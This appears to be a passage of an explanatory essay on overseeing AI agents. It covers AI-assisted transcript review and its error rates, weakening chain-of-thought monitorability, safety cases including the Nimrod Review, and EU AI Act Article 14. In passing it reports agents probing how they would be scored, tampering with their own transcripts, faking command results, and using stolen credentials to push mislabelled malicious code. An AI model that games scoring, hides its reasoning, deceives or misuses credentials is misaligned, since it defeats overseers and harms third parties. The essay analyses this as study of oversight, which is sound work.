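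Several tools now do this kind of reading for anyone with a large set of transcripts. Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary words and uses a language model to search every transcript for it. Anthropic's Clio sorts conversations by topic and summarises each group.

Older tools search for exact text. OpenAI used one to collect most of the transcripts, by searching for the message board's address. Anyone can see what such a search will find, but it misses whatever the agents worded differently and can match a lot of irrelevant text. The investigators used text patterns to look for traps that agents had set to learn how their work would be scored. The patterns matched 351 entries, most of which the investigators expect to be false alarms.

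### How often were the AI readers wrong?

The investigators could best measure errors on questions with definite answers. To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, they took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search for the command that posted each one. It found the exact command for 93, a likely author for another six, and no author for the last one. Since many transcripts also had short gaps, the investigators concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

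The same check had given a much worse result on the investigators' second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 messages in that sample concerned the attack, and the AI agent traced three of them to the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, so the agent had missed at least half of the traceable messages. Since even OpenAI found only six of the fifteen, most of the attack had taken place in transcripts the investigators had never seen. Reading the 285 transcripts more carefully could not have revealed this gap. OpenAI then gave the investigators a much fuller set.

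The investigators also needed to know when each action took place, which the transcripts didn't record. AI agents wrote a program to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test it, the investigators hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and compared it with the program's estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test mostly covered stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere were probably larger.

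Questions of judgement were harder to check. A sweep found that at least 20% of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Some agents had succeeded in faking the results of their commands, and the first sweep for deception missed this entirely. A sweep designed to find such fakes found 96 transcripts containing them but still missed some, including the work of the agent that had started the message board. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but they show that a long log can also contain false results.

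A second AI reader did not always correct the first. One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face and labelled it as routine diagnostics. The AI reader that summarised this episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying.

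GPT-5.6 Sol's role as a reader was also awkward, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' mistakes, but for these records that would take decades.

How much an error rate matters depends on the question. When Anthropic tested Clio in 2024 on artificial conversations with known topics, it was about 94% accurate. That is accurate enough to estimate how many people ask a chatbot about cooking, but much less reassuring for an overseer looking for a single act of sabotage, which may be in one of the conversations Clio gets wrong.

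### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

The investigators learned a great deal from the agents' written reasoning, because many agents wrote openly that they were trying to fool the scoring software. But a model can also do part of its reasoning in the calculations that produce each token, and those calculations do not appear in the transcript.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties overseers rely on are weakening. In one test, AISI gave models maths problems and had them answer without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of the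 problems' difficulty, and a model may need only seconds.

The test measures what a model can do without writing, not how often it leaves out steps when it is free to write. AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting particular content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. It gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, so the evidence shows that written reasoning can be incomplete but not how incomplete a typical record is.

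The trend will probably continue. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the full paper behind AISI's findings. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to ordinary progress. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some later stages of training can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

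Reading faster doesn't help when the reasoning isn't in the record. Suppose an AI agent maintains a hospital's patient-sorting software and raises the temperature that counts as a fever from 38°C to 39°C. If it writes that this will help the hospital meet its target for waiting times, a reviewer will see at once that something is wrong. If it doesn't write down its reason, she sees only the new number. She can still judge the change on medical grounds, because the change is in the log. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability in terms of a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, so written reasoning is only one part of what an overseer can use.

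### Safety cases and the Nimrod Review

A log shows what happened, but someone still has to argue that the system is safe enough to use. In many dangerous industries, that argument is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

A safety case usually starts from one main claim and splits it into smaller ones until evidence supports each one. A hospital's main claim might be that its software is safe enough for the emergency department. One smaller claim would be that the software sends every patient with chest pain straight to a doctor, which a program can check. Another would be that staff tick the chest-pain box when they should, which an audit of 500 patient records might support. A reader who doubts the audit can go straight to that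 part of the argument.

Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching a very hot pipe. BAE Systems, which did most of the work on the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, indicated that it was satisfied without having read BAE's reports.

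Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft. He found that safety cases were often too long, repetitive and full of impenetrable detail, partly because a thick document helped to justify the bill, which he called the "thud factor". Safety cases also tended to give minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so a reader could not tell which pages mattered. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them succinct, accessible, easy to understand, light on documents and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted the people who operate a system, rather than consultants, to write its risk case.

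Length was only part of what went wrong. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they could have made the same assumption in a ten-page document. But a list of unresolved hazards is much harder to overlook in ten pages than in several volumes.

AI companies have only begun to write safety cases, and the cases are not all meant to show the same thing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

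It makes sense for safety cases to cover training as well as release. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. A safety case written for release would not have covered it.

The Nimrod Review helps to identify two weaknesses in OpenAI's plan. First, OpenAI wants its safety cases to be "comprehensive", and a comprehensive argument about a system this complex could easily become too long to audit. Second, OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, but expects one of the main ways of monitoring its models to get worse. An argument that worked for one model may therefore fail for the next, and someone has to notice which claim is no longer true. A similar problem arose with the Nimrod, because people kept relying on its long safety record as the aircraft aged.

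Anthropic has committed to a narrower review. It says it will look for serious conflicts with its published principles for Claude in a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses to shape the model's behaviour in the later stages of training. It will describe the process in its Risk Reports, so outsiders can judge the method in a few pages without reading the data. The sample could still miss a rare problem. Anthropic also limits the review to conflicts that Claude can detect, so the review shares some of the risks of METR's AI readers.

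*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) takes a third approach. It argues that safeguards would stop a model from stealing a company's data even if it tried, rather than that the model is harmless. In its example, a team of testers builds the most effective data-stealing attacks it can and measures how often they get past the safeguards. The argument depends on three claims: that the testers' attacks were about as good as the model's would be, that the safeguards work as well in real use as in the tests, and that the developers were cautious when they estimated the remaining risk. This is close to what Haddon-Cave asked for, since a reader knows exactly which claims to doubt. But to check the first claim properly, the reader would have to go back to the test transcripts.

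### Does the law say how much a person can read?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital's software would qualify. Its overseer must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help her stay aware that people tend to trust a machine's recommendations too much.

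The article sets no limit on how much material a company can give an overseer, and no minimum time for reading it. Its closest thing to a numerical requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most cases two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Other articles of the EU AI Act help a little. Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", although it may be impossible to be both concise and complete about a complicated system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but it could do so without anyone opening them.

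Suppose the hospital's software scores 300 patients a day and a nurse needs two minutes to check each explanation. Checking them all would take ten hours. If the hospital gives her one hour a day, she can check 30, or a tenth of the total. A regulator might decide that this isn't effective oversight, but Article 14 doesn't specify what share would be enough. It would be hard to write one number into a law that covers everything from exam marking to border control. Still, as the article stands, a hospital could name a qualified nurse as the overseer without showing that she has time to do the job.

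Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

Even then, the article will not cover incidents like the one METR investigated. It applies only to high-risk uses, and the Act exempts most research and testing done before a system goes on the market.
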